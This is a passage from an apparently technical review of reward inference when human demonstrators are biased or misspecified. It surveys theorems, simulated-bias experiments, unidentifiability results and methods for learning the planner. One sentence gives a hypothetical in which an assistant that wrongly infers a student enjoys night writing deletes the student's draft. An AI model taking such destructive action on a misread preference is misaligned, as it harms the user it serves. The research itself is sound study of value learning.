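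To rule out large errors, the true reward must belong to a restricted class and the algorithm must choose from that class. A rule for choosing among the rewards that fit is not enough alone, because if two rewards produce the same behaviour, any rule must be wrong about at least one of them. Choosing a reward in the middle of the set that fits can at best halve the largest error. An assumption about the true reward is not enough alone either, because for every true reward, there is another that fits the same behaviour but differs greatly once the discount factor or the dynamics change.

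Restricting the allowed reward functions never weakens a positive result and can remove a negative one. If the reward cannot depend on the next state, it cannot be reallocated among next states. If only one transition has a reward, potential shaping is impossible, although in that case the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal anyway. When rewards depend only on the state and action, however, potential shaping itself involves the transition probabilities, so wrong dynamics can still change the ranking of policies.

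Restricting which outcomes can have reward can prevent a small error in the behavioural model from causing a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a taxi driver is indifferent between one fare now and another five steps later, and only the fares have reward. If the driver's discount factor is 0.9, the later fare must be worth 1.69 times as much as the earlier one. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 would estimate this ratio as 1.60, which is only slightly too low, but one who assumes 0.99 would estimate it as 1.05.

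Uncertain prior knowledge can work in the same way. If the true reward has a 95% chance of belonging to some class, and the algorithm chooses from that class whenever a reward in it fits, any guarantee for the class holds with at least 95% probability. Skalse and Abate suggest classes of simple or sparse rewards, but leave a fuller analysis to later work.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more encouraging result for a restricted setting. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with bounded weights, and that the observer watches the same demonstrator in several environments with known dynamics. The demonstrator is softly optimal, but for slightly wrong weights or at a different temperature from the one the observer assumes. An agent that is softly optimal for the inferred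 reward then loses at most a constant times the demonstrator's own worst loss in these environments, plus an estimation error that shrinks with more data.

If the assumed temperature is wrong, the demonstrator's loss is at most a fixed quantity times the square of the relative error in the inverse temperature. The bound is 0.01 times that quantity for a 10% error and 0.25 times for a 50% error. The temperature affects this loss, even though it doesn't change the ranking, because the loss includes the entropy bonus. More demonstrations do not remove the loss.

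The proof also requires the demonstrator's reward weights to be very close to the true ones. With a temperature of 1, feature vectors of length at most 1 and ten steps per trajectory, they can differ by at most 1/110, ignoring differences that never affect behaviour. The demonstrator's mistake must also be equivalent to following a nearby reward of the same form, the kind of mistake that Skalse and Abate's condition allows. The result does not cover false beliefs about the dynamics, or biases that no nearby reward can reproduce.

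A good fit to the data doesn't show that the demonstrator follows the assumed behavioural model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes behavioural misspecification, where the demonstrator does not follow that model, from statistical misspecification, where the fitted functions cannot represent the right policy or action values. Its error bounds apply within the soft model. Better estimation can therefore bring the observer closer to the reward the model implies even when that reward differs from the demonstrator's own.

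To learn about the behavioural model, the observer needs some other source of information about the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which describes reward inference as highly brittle to misspecification, proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known.

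## What do tests with biased demonstrators show?

The misspecification theorems cover every possible reward, including many that no real person would have. Experiments can test particular biases in particular tasks. In these experiments, the observer chooses a behavioural model in advance, the demonstrator departs from it in a known way, and the experimenter measures how much less accurate the inferred reward becomes.

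### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan and colleagues put many biases into one framework. They started from the equation for optimal values,

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

and changed one part of it at a time.

| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Noise | Replace the maximum by an average over actions with softmax weights |
| Illusion of control | Raise each transition probability to the power $n$ and rescale |
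| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each transition probability by $e^{\omega(r+\gamma V)}$ and rescale |
| Loss aversion | Shrink large gains and losses with a logarithm, then multiply losses by $c$ |
| Caring about the best moment | Replace the sum of rewards by something close to their maximum |
| Short-sightedness | Lower $\gamma$, or look only $h$ steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Divide $r+V$ by $1+kV$ |

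The noisy demonstrator resembles a softly optimal one without the entropy bonus, because it values each state by the reward it will actually get from then on, taking its later mistakes into account. All the other demonstrators take the best action according to their distorted values.

Chan and colleagues simulated these demonstrators in 20 random decision processes with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states carry a reward, each with four possible values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knows the demonstrator's bias exactly and applies Bayes' rule to trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps. The score is the log loss of the observer's final probability for the true reward, so lower is better. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, an observer who learns nothing scores 4.16.

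With enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made inference better than with a perfect planner. Optimism with $\omega = 3.16$ did best at 30 steps, followed by the illusion of control with $n = 0.1$ and noise with $\beta = 10$. Despite the name "illusion of control", a demonstrator with $n = 0.1$ underestimates its control, treating a 90% chance as about 55%. These are the best settings of each bias, and many others made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

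A 5 × 5 gridworld with slippery ice, holes and two rewards gave similar results, and shows why a bias can help. A perfect planner detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 0 or 1. A demonstrator that looks only five steps ahead takes the nearer reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0, so an observer can infer which value it has from this demonstrator's behaviour but not from the perfect planner's.

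In the third test, a driver must merge into a lane that contains two slower cars, and the observer must infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. The driver replans constantly, looking 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the observer knows how many. The last two columns come from a separate method that estimates a single set of weights.

| Planning horizon | Log loss (1.39 if nothing is learned) | Similarity of estimated weights to true ones | Return from using the estimate (optimal = 1) |
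|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merges between the two cars whatever the weight, so the observer learns almost nothing. With the shorter horizons, a driver who cares enough about speed leaves the road to overtake. The log losses are almost exactly what we would expect if two of the four weights lead to overtaking at a horizon of 3 ($\log 2 = 0.693$) and the split is three to one at a horizon of 5 ($\tfrac34 \log 3 = 0.824$). The observer learns little beyond which group the weight belongs to. Chan and colleagues also started the single-estimate method's search at the true weights, an advantage no real observer would have.

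### When the observer doesn't know about the bias

Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume noisy rationality with $\beta = 10$, whatever the demonstrator's real bias. This worsened reward inference far more than any differences between the biases did. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep the prior.

In one gridworld example, a demonstrator who looks at most four steps ahead never sees the more distant reward, so heads for the nearer one. An observer who assumes the demonstrator is noisily rational concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

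This can be worse than learning nothing. Suppose the near reward is worth 2, and the distant one is worth either 1 or 4 with equal probability. The log loss of the prior is 0.69. The short-sighted demonstrator always takes the near reward. An observer who assumes a softmax with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting gives that choice a probability of 73% if the distant reward is 1 and 12% if it is 4. After three such choices, the observer gives the value 4 a probability of only 0.4%. If 4 is the true value, the log loss is 5.4, and the average over both cases is 2.7. Each further demonstration increases the average loss. An observer with the right model would stay at 0.69, because the choices carry no information about the distant reward.

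Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so it makes the damage look about as bad as possible. An observer who had to act on the inference would lose at most the difference between the two rewards.

A rough model of the demonstrator's bias often helped a good deal. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong amount did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. The same was true of an observer who modelled a fixed planning horizon as heavy discounting, or heavy discounting as a fixed planning horizon.

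Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, tested an observer that assumed soft optimality, and gradually varied how much the demonstrators' actual policies differed from the assumed ones. In gridworlds where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, some demonstrators underestimated that risk and others discounted the future too heavily. Small differences in policy led to small errors in the inferred reward. Results were similar in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play.

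Hong and colleagues also proved a bound that explains this pattern. If the logarithm of each action probability is concave enough in the reward parameters, with curvature of at least $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{actual policy} \,\Vert\, \text{assumed policy})\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the true parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the policies are in the states that the demonstrator visits. The bound assumes that the right model would identify the reward uniquely. This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's proof that nearly identical behaviour can come from very different rewards, but the constant $c$ reconciles them. For a softmax over two actions, $c$ is at most $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the better action. At 99%, the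 bound is already about 200 times the difference between the policies. Without the concavity condition, Hong and colleagues could construct tiny biases that cause very large errors.

Hong and colleagues also had ten people play Lunar Lander with the landing pad in assigned positions, then trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-optimal play would therefore tend to infer that the pad was closer to the start than it was. As Hong and colleagues blended more of the imitation policy into the assumed model, the error in the inferred position fell steadily.

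The error had to fall to about zero by the end of the blend, because at that point the observer's model matches the demonstrator. The absence of jumps along the way is the informative result. Real improvements to a model rarely move straight towards the truth, though, so correcting one bias and leaving another could make the inferred reward worse.

### Mistakes that repeat

The softmax models treat each mistake as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the observer knows the reward, a softmax model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it assumes that past actions have no bearing on the next one once the current state is known.

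Suppose the model gives route A a probability of 20% each day, independently. The probability that a person takes it four days in a row is then 1 in 625. If one person in five always takes route A out of habit, the probability is 1 in 5. This also affects reward inference, because each repetition is new evidence that the person likes route A if the noise is independent, but the second, third and fourth days add no evidence if the choice is a habit.

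Laidlaw and Dragan apply the softmax to whole policies:

$$P(\pi) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi)\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. A person draws one policy, more probably a good one, and keeps to it. The observer starts with this distribution and updates it as the person acts. Before taking the reward into account, Laidlaw and Dragan favour policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same state.

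There are too many policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network that turns 1,000 random numbers into a policy. The training favours policies that earn a high return and differ from one another. They sampled 50,000 policies, recorded a game from each, and trained another network to predict the next action from everything the player had done so far.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Neither soft optimality, which they call Boltzmann rationality, nor a model of perfect play predicted the players' actions better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The policy distribution predicted them nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people, though it was given no human data before each game of about three minutes.

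Part of this result arises because most of the recorded actions were people standing still. A version of the method with no information about the reward also seemed to predict well, largely because it learned to predict inaction. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, that version did poorly and soft optimality did better than before, but the policy distribution was still more accurate than either.

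They assumed the players' reward was the game's objective rather than inferring it. They argue that if a model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer the correct reward. I think this is too strong. As we saw, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality identifies the best actions whenever the demonstrator takes them most often, even if all the predicted probabilities are wrong. The argument is better for consistent mistakes, because they can make the wrong action the most frequent one.

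Errors of attention can also last for a whole trip. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who notice only some of the objects on a road and plan as if the rest weren't there. One of these drivers tended to overlook ice, on which a car slips sideways 40% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues gave a standard method the true rewards for cones, parked cars and the goal, and had it fit the noise, the discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice. The fitted driver was too erratic and sometimes missed the goal. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly avoided one of them.

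A more flexible reward, such as the log-policy reward, might have fitted better, but it still wouldn't capture the link between one oversight and the next on the same trip. It would also wrongly imply that the driver likes ice, when the driver simply hadn't seen it.

### Does good prediction show that the reward is right?

The simulated car mechanic mentioned earlier also didn't fit the assumed model. Ziebart and colleagues computed the optimal action values for fixed weights on the owner's cost, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. They added Gaussian noise to each value, and the mechanic took the action with the highest total. Soft optimality differs in two ways: it requires Gumbel noise, and its action values allow for future noise. The model's error rate still soon reached the lowest level that the randomness in the mechanic's choices allowed.

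The form of the noise probably mattered little here. For a choice between two actions, Gaussian and Gumbel noise, scaled to match, give probabilities that differ by at most about one percentage point. The differences are in rare choices, which hardly affect an error rate. As we saw, though, they can change the estimated strength of a preference.

Ziebart and colleagues scored only the predictions, which can be right even when the recovered weights are wrong. Suppose every repair takes one hour for each £100 it costs. A penalty of 1 per £100 and a penalty of 1 per hour then predict the same repairs, although the first describes a mechanic who wants to save the customer money and the second describes a mechanic in a hurry. More data from the same garage would improve the predictions without distinguishing the two penalties. A new tool that made the expensive repairs quick would distinguish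 them, because the hurried mechanic would start to recommend those repairs.

A test on human data shows the same gap between prediction and reward. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The standard method in their comparison assumes soft optimality over the full horizon. It trains a reward to distinguish the participants' actions from a policy's, while the policy learns to earn that reward. Their own method trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy learns from the rewards within a set number of steps and a learned estimate of all later rewards. Another network sets each policy's weight in each situation.

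The table shows how well each method predicted actions in road layouts and traffic that Kim and colleagues held out of training. Both tasks have five actions, so assigning each one equal probability gives a log loss of 1.61.

| Method | Crossing: correct | Crossing: log loss | Highway: correct | Highway: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft optimality, full horizon | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
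| One limited horizon | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Horizon varies with the situation | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

Modelling the participants as having limited foresight improved prediction in both tasks, and letting the amount of foresight vary improved it further. But copying the participants' actions directly, without inferring a reward, predicted their actions best. Prediction accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to infer a reward in these tasks.

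The log losses for full-horizon soft optimality are so high that the training procedure is probably partly to blame. A softly optimal demonstrator with no preferences chooses uniformly at random if the number of actions and the length of the task don't vary, so a soft model fitted by maximum likelihood shouldn't do much worse than 1.61, the log loss from random choice. The trained policy was instead severely overconfident. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against soft optimality than it first appears.

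The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. The rewards from the standard and the new method had an average correlation of about 0.75 for the crossing task and 0.86 for the highway. Two training runs of the same method agreed about as closely, at 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for the highway. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so the correlation can't show whether both methods found roughly what the participants wanted or both made the same mistake.

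Kim and colleagues used questionnaires to look for outside evidence about foresight. The inferred planning depth varied less in more anxious participants (correlation −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for task scores. On the highway, more impulsive participants changed their planning depth more when another car was close. These links offer some support for the inferred depth, but they don't test the reward.

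### What simulated demonstrators cannot establish

A simulation can show how a given bias would affect a given method, but not how common the bias is or how people combine it with other biases. Chan and colleagues chose simulation partly because experimenters can't assign biases to people or observe their rewards. Asking people what they want doesn't get around the problem of unobserved rewards, because the experimenter needs a model of how people report their preferences to interpret the answers, and that model may also be wrong.

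A simulation also tends to favour whichever model generated its data. *LESS is More* compares the usual softmax over trajectories with an alternative that gives less weight to trajectories with many close neighbours. In 1,200 simulated sets of demonstrations from each model, inference worked better when the observer assumed the model that had produced the data. Choosing between the two models for human demonstrators therefore requires data on human behaviour.

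The usual workaround is to give people a goal and treat it as their true reward. Hong and colleagues did this with the landing pad. *CRED* (2026), which proposes a way to choose the questions a robot asks about people's preferences, did the same with the task instructions it gave 25 participants. On a tabletop task, the inferred rewards had a median correlation of 0.97 with the instructed ones. This is good evidence that the method can recover instructions people are trying to follow, but weaker evidence about preferences nobody gave them. People may add preferences of their own, such as keeping further from an obstacle than they were told.

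*LESS is More* avoids this problem by using a control group. In an online study with 80 participants, one group chose between a route to the left of an obstacle and an equally long route to the right, with a bad route included as an attention check. They went left 47.5% of the time, a baseline that reflects any preference for one side, whatever its cause. Another group saw the same routes plus two more on the right that were similar to the original right-hand route. The softmax over trajectories, which here amounts to soft optimality, predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, while the alternative predicts no change. The actual share was 41%.

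The result rules out the softmax prediction, but the second group had only 37 people, too few to estimate precisely how much the extra routes matter. The participants also chose among drawn routes rather than planning one step at a time. Still, the design tests a behavioural model on real people without assuming that anyone knows their reward.

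## Can the demonstrator's decision process be learned from data?

An observer who doubts the standard behavioural models cannot infer both the right model and the reward from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*. They prove that for any observed policy $\pi$ and any reward $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$, because $p$ can be the rule that returns $\pi$ for every reward.

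Excluding planners that ignore the reward doesn't help much. A driver who always takes the motorway may still be seeking the worst route under the opposite reward, and an app built on this assumption would send the driver on the longest route it could find. Or the driver may get a reward of 1 for every turn that leads along the motorway and never look beyond the next turn. This reward is the noise-free counterpart of the log-policy reward.

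More data cannot rule these explanations out, since the theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly. Watching the driver in other cities may not help either, because a driver who always picks the worst route could do so in those cities too.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude the odd ones, because simplicity can't separate a reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, adds almost nothing to that length.

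Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the odd explanations are simpler than the sensible one. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can be used to compute it, so their program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The explanation "follow $\pi$, whatever the reward" is barely longer than that shortest program. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. If the shortest description of people's habits includes their goals and biases, the sensible explanation is about as short as the odd ones. They doubt this because a sensible explanation must also specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture.

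The observer therefore has to assume something that behaviour can't reveal. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. That doesn't rule out a driver who always picks the worst route, so they also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks. If we have paid the driver to hurry, for example, we know the reward, and taking the motorway shows that they aren't looking for the worst route.

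### Fitting the temperature

The smallest extension of soft optimality is to estimate the temperature instead of fixing it. Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so a careful driver who cares little about time looks the same as a careless one who cares a lot. The observer needs to know at least one reward from outside the data to tell them apart.

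Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, get it from a calibration phase. They give people a known reward $r'$ to pursue and choose the rationality coefficient that makes the resulting actions most likely:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_t \log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t;\, r').$$

Suppose we pay a driver to save time and offer only the 20-minute motorway and the 25-minute back street. If the driver takes the motorway nine times in ten, the temperature is $5/\log 9$, or about 2.3 minutes. At this temperature, if the driver takes the 23-minute river road instead of the motorway on two mornings in ten, the view is worth about −0.2 minutes, so the driver hardly cares about it.

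But this calibration applies to an ordinary morning only if the driver cares as much about each minute then as during the test. If the payment made the driver care twice as much, the everyday temperature is 4.6 minutes and the driver dislikes the view by the equivalent of 3.3 minutes.

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration in gridworlds where the reward depends on the colours of the squares. For each simulated person, they fitted the coefficient using five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. The fitted coefficient did about as well as the true one, and much better than a default of 1 when the simulated person was very noisy.

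Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose one candidate reward makes option A better by 2, another makes option B better by 2, and the first is correct. If the person picks B by mistake, the odds shift towards the wrong reward by a factor of $e^{2\beta}$. The factor is 1.2 for an assumed $\beta$ of 0.1, 7.4 for 1 and about 400 for 3. Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low guess when a good estimate isn't available. But a guess that is too low can also mislead. In the river road example, setting $\beta$ too low (the temperature too high) makes a driver who likes the view seem to dislike it.

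The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases, who chose noisily according to distorted values. The benchmark was an observer with a perfect model of the bias. Fitting $\beta$ worked better than the default value for short-sighted people and for people who care mostly about the best moment of an experience. It did not help with optimists and pessimists, and it often did much worse than the perfect model. One reason is that the fitted $\beta$ for an optimist varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on one task was wrong for the next. Extreme short-sightedness caused a different problem, because the soft model could reproduce the behaviour well but did so equally well with nearly every candidate reward.

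In a study with seven people, fitting $\beta$ improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations, which the researchers had made hard to perform by using slippery controls. Fitting $\beta$ made little difference when people compared two routes, because they nearly always chose correctly. The sample is too small to show how large the benefit is, but the results suggest that demonstrations and comparisons shouldn't share one value of $\beta$.

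### Letting rationality vary

People also differ from each other. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator $i$ a rationality coefficient $\beta_i$ and a personal error $\epsilon_i$ in the reward weights. Demonstrator $i$ is then softly optimal, at a temperature of 1, for the weights

$$\beta_i\,(\theta + \epsilon_i),$$

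where $\theta$ holds the true weights that everyone shares. The gradient for $\theta$ adds up each person's mismatch between observed and expected features, multiplied by $\beta_i$, so careful demonstrators count for more.

If several people share a reward, their relative temperatures can be inferred from their choices. If one driver uses the motorway, the river road and the back street on 70%, 20% and 10% of mornings, a second driver with the same reward and twice the temperature would use them on 52%, 28% and 20%. If the second driver used the back street more than the river road, no temperature could explain the difference, and the two drivers would have to differ in their preferences or biases.

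The personal errors are harder to estimate. Suppose three drivers act as if the view were worth 1, 2 and 3 minutes. Its true value may be 2, with one driver undervaluing it and one overvaluing it, or it may be 3, with two drivers undervaluing it. Both explanations give the same likelihood, and Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true weights are not the only ones that maximize it. A bias that everyone shares will tend to enter the estimated reward. One way to supply the missing information is to declare limits on how much each demonstrator loses, as in Kim and colleagues' method.

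Rationality can also vary from place to place, as with a driver who is careful on the motorway and careless in town. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) estimates a level of expertise for each person in each state, though it learns a policy and not a reward. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, applies the idea to rewards by making the probability of a trajectory proportional to

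$$\exp\Big(-\sum_s \beta(s)\, c(s)\Big),$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of state $s$. With one demonstrator only the product of the two functions matters, so a driver who is careless in town looks like one who doesn't mind what happens there. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share the same costs and differ in $\beta(s)$. Even this isn't enough if the functions can take any form, because doubling the cost of driving in town and halving everyone's care there changes nothing. Lerner makes both functions linear in known features, but did not run the planned experiments, so it remains unclear how well this works.

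### Modelling a named cause of error

A single temperature coefficient describes how erratic a demonstrator is without explaining why. If the observer has a good idea of the cause, the observer can model it and distinguish between errors that the coefficient treats as the same.

In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) learn the decision process of people who can't see exactly where they are. The demonstrator receives noisy observations, forms a belief about the state, and acts on that belief, but the observer sees only the resulting movement. Straub and colleagues therefore track a probability distribution over what the demonstrator might believe at each moment, and use it to compute how likely the next movement is. They then choose the costs and noise levels that make the whole recording most likely. To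 make this fast enough to be practical, they approximate the dynamics as linear near the recorded path and the beliefs as normal distributions. The model can also include maximum causal entropy noise for variation that noise in perception and movement doesn't explain.

In the clearest example, a demonstrator has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side. The target is away from the light, and the demonstrator judges its position less accurately the further it is from the light. It therefore goes to the light first to find out where it is, then heads for the target. Straub and colleagues simulated 100 such trips by a demonstrator with no preference for the light. A maximum causal entropy method without a model of perception inferred that the demonstrator preferred the bright side of the room. Their own method correctly attributed the detour to the demonstrator's uncertainty about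 its position.

They also simulated four control tasks, with 100 sets of parameters per task and 50 trajectories per set. The table gives the median error in the estimated costs and noise levels, as a fraction of the true value.

| Task | With a model of perception | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
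| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The comparison favours the new method because the simulated demonstrators perceived and moved according to its assumptions. The baseline also had to use estimated control signals, and maximum causal entropy was not designed to infer noise levels. The results show that movement data can contain enough information to distinguish a demonstrator's costs from their perception, given the right form for both. Straub and colleagues expect problems when there are many parameters to estimate or when beliefs are far from bell-shaped, for example when someone thinks they are in one of two places.

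Some biases are harder to infer from behaviour than others. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to overlook cones, parked cars and ice, and tried to recover these tendencies from 125 trips each, with the rewards known. They recovered the tendency to overlook cones more accurately than the tendency to overlook parked cars. The penalty is 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a car, so in their model a driver notices a car that matters to the route almost regardless of bias. Tendencies to overlook the most dangerous obstacles may therefore be the hardest to measure.

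An observer can sometimes infer a bias and a preference together. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, an observer whose model allows only random noise is confident that Alice doesn't care about the task. If the model also allows hyperbolic discounting, the observer never becomes confident of this, because procrastination can explain the delay.

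But naming the wrong cause of a mistake is risky. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who blames hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. An assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

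### Learning the whole planner

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn the planner itself instead of naming a cause. They used a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of value iteration. It takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Because the network is differentiable, the observer can adjust its weights until it reproduces the demonstrator's policies. The observer can then hold the weights fixed and adjust the reward until the network reproduces a new policy.

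The tasks were random 14 × 14 gridworlds with seven rewarded squares, in which moves sometimes went sideways. The six kinds of demonstrator were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, and two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, one of which foresees its own temptations. Each had a noise-free version and a noisy version that applied a softmax to its action values. The observer had 8,000 policies from each demonstrator. In one method, it knew the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other method, it knew none of the rewards. It first trained its planning network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the network and its reward estimates together.

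The score is the return from planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible return. The reported scores are averages over the six demonstrators in each group.

| How the observer models the demonstrator | Noise-free | Noisy | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
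| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Assuming optimality worked well for noise-free demonstrators, even biased ones, and badly for noisy ones. When the demonstrator planned optimally but acted with softmax noise, this assumption recovered only 8.5% of the possible return. Assuming Boltzmann rationality worked well for noisy demonstrators and badly for noise-free ones, though its worst failures were much milder. Learning the planner roughly matched the better assumption in each group, and the observer didn't need to know whether the demonstrator was noisy.

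The last row is the reason for Shah and colleagues' pessimism. They replaced the network with an exact planning calculation, which scored 98% on the optimal demonstrator, compared with 87% and 89% for the two learned planners. The network's planning errors therefore lowered the score by about ten points. Wrongly assuming optimality lowered the exact planner's score by only one or two points for most of the noise-free biased demonstrators. Shah and colleagues suggest that the wrong assumption does so little damage here because, if the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square and stays there, the observer learns where that square is and needs little else to plan well.

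This argument applies only to noise-free demonstrators. Across all twelve demonstrators, the learned planners did much better than the exact one because the exact one assumed the wrong amount of noise. Shah and colleagues did not test an exact soft planner with a fitted temperature, which would have been a fairer comparison.

The experiments showed that the assumption of near-optimality is essential when no rewards are known. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, adjusting the planner and the rewards together recovered only 3% of the possible return. Yet this version was the best at predicting an optimal demonstrator's moves when the walls changed, getting 72% correct. The exact planner, with nearly perfect rewards, predicted only 26%, partly because several moves often tie for best. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore appears in practice too, and prediction tests don't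 detect it.

Later work suggests that the obstacle was the network, not the idea of learning from known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* skips the planner and trains a network to go straight from behaviour to reward. On Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, it came close to the maximum score for every demonstrator and always did at least as well as their method with known rewards. It also worked on a simulated robot task of picking up an object and placing it somewhere, even though the arm in the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal, against 90% with the true rewards, while standard imitation methods got no closer than the starting point.

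That robot result used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards. The method also requires new demonstrators to behave like those in the training data. If the training demonstrators tended to point past the goal and new users stop short of it, the network will correct in the wrong direction. When the demonstrators are human, someone still has to know what the training group wanted.

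Most of these methods also treat the decision process as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes this about earlier work and studies demonstrators who are still learning.

### Errors that more data will not correct

Steinhardt and Evans warn that a wrong model of the demonstrator's situation can do as much damage as a wrong model of their biases. They discuss mistakes an observer may make about the demonstrator's available actions, information, and long-term plans.

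Suppose an observer thinks a driver could save five minutes by using a toll bridge, but the driver's car isn't allowed on it. Under soft optimality, every trip by another road counts as further evidence that the driver dislikes the bridge, so the estimated dislike grows without limit. The observer can make a similar mistake about what people know. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to have wanted a walk, and if the observer always assumes that people know the opening hours, more such trips will strengthen the error.

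Long-term plans are difficult to infer from behaviour because the actions that reveal them are rare. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of how the person pursues it might predict only 98%, so a method that selects for accuracy would choose the model with the wrong goal. The mistake shows only when a shortcut to the goal appears and the person takes it. Rohin Shah, who republished the essay, notes that some of these practical problems would disappear if the observer knew the person's entire policy.

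Intervening can reveal some errors that watching can't. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from successes and failures that the observer can't see. Suppose the user registers a success as a success with probability $u$ and mistakes a failure for one with probability $v$. An option that really succeeds with probability $\mu$ then seems to succeed with probability

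$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

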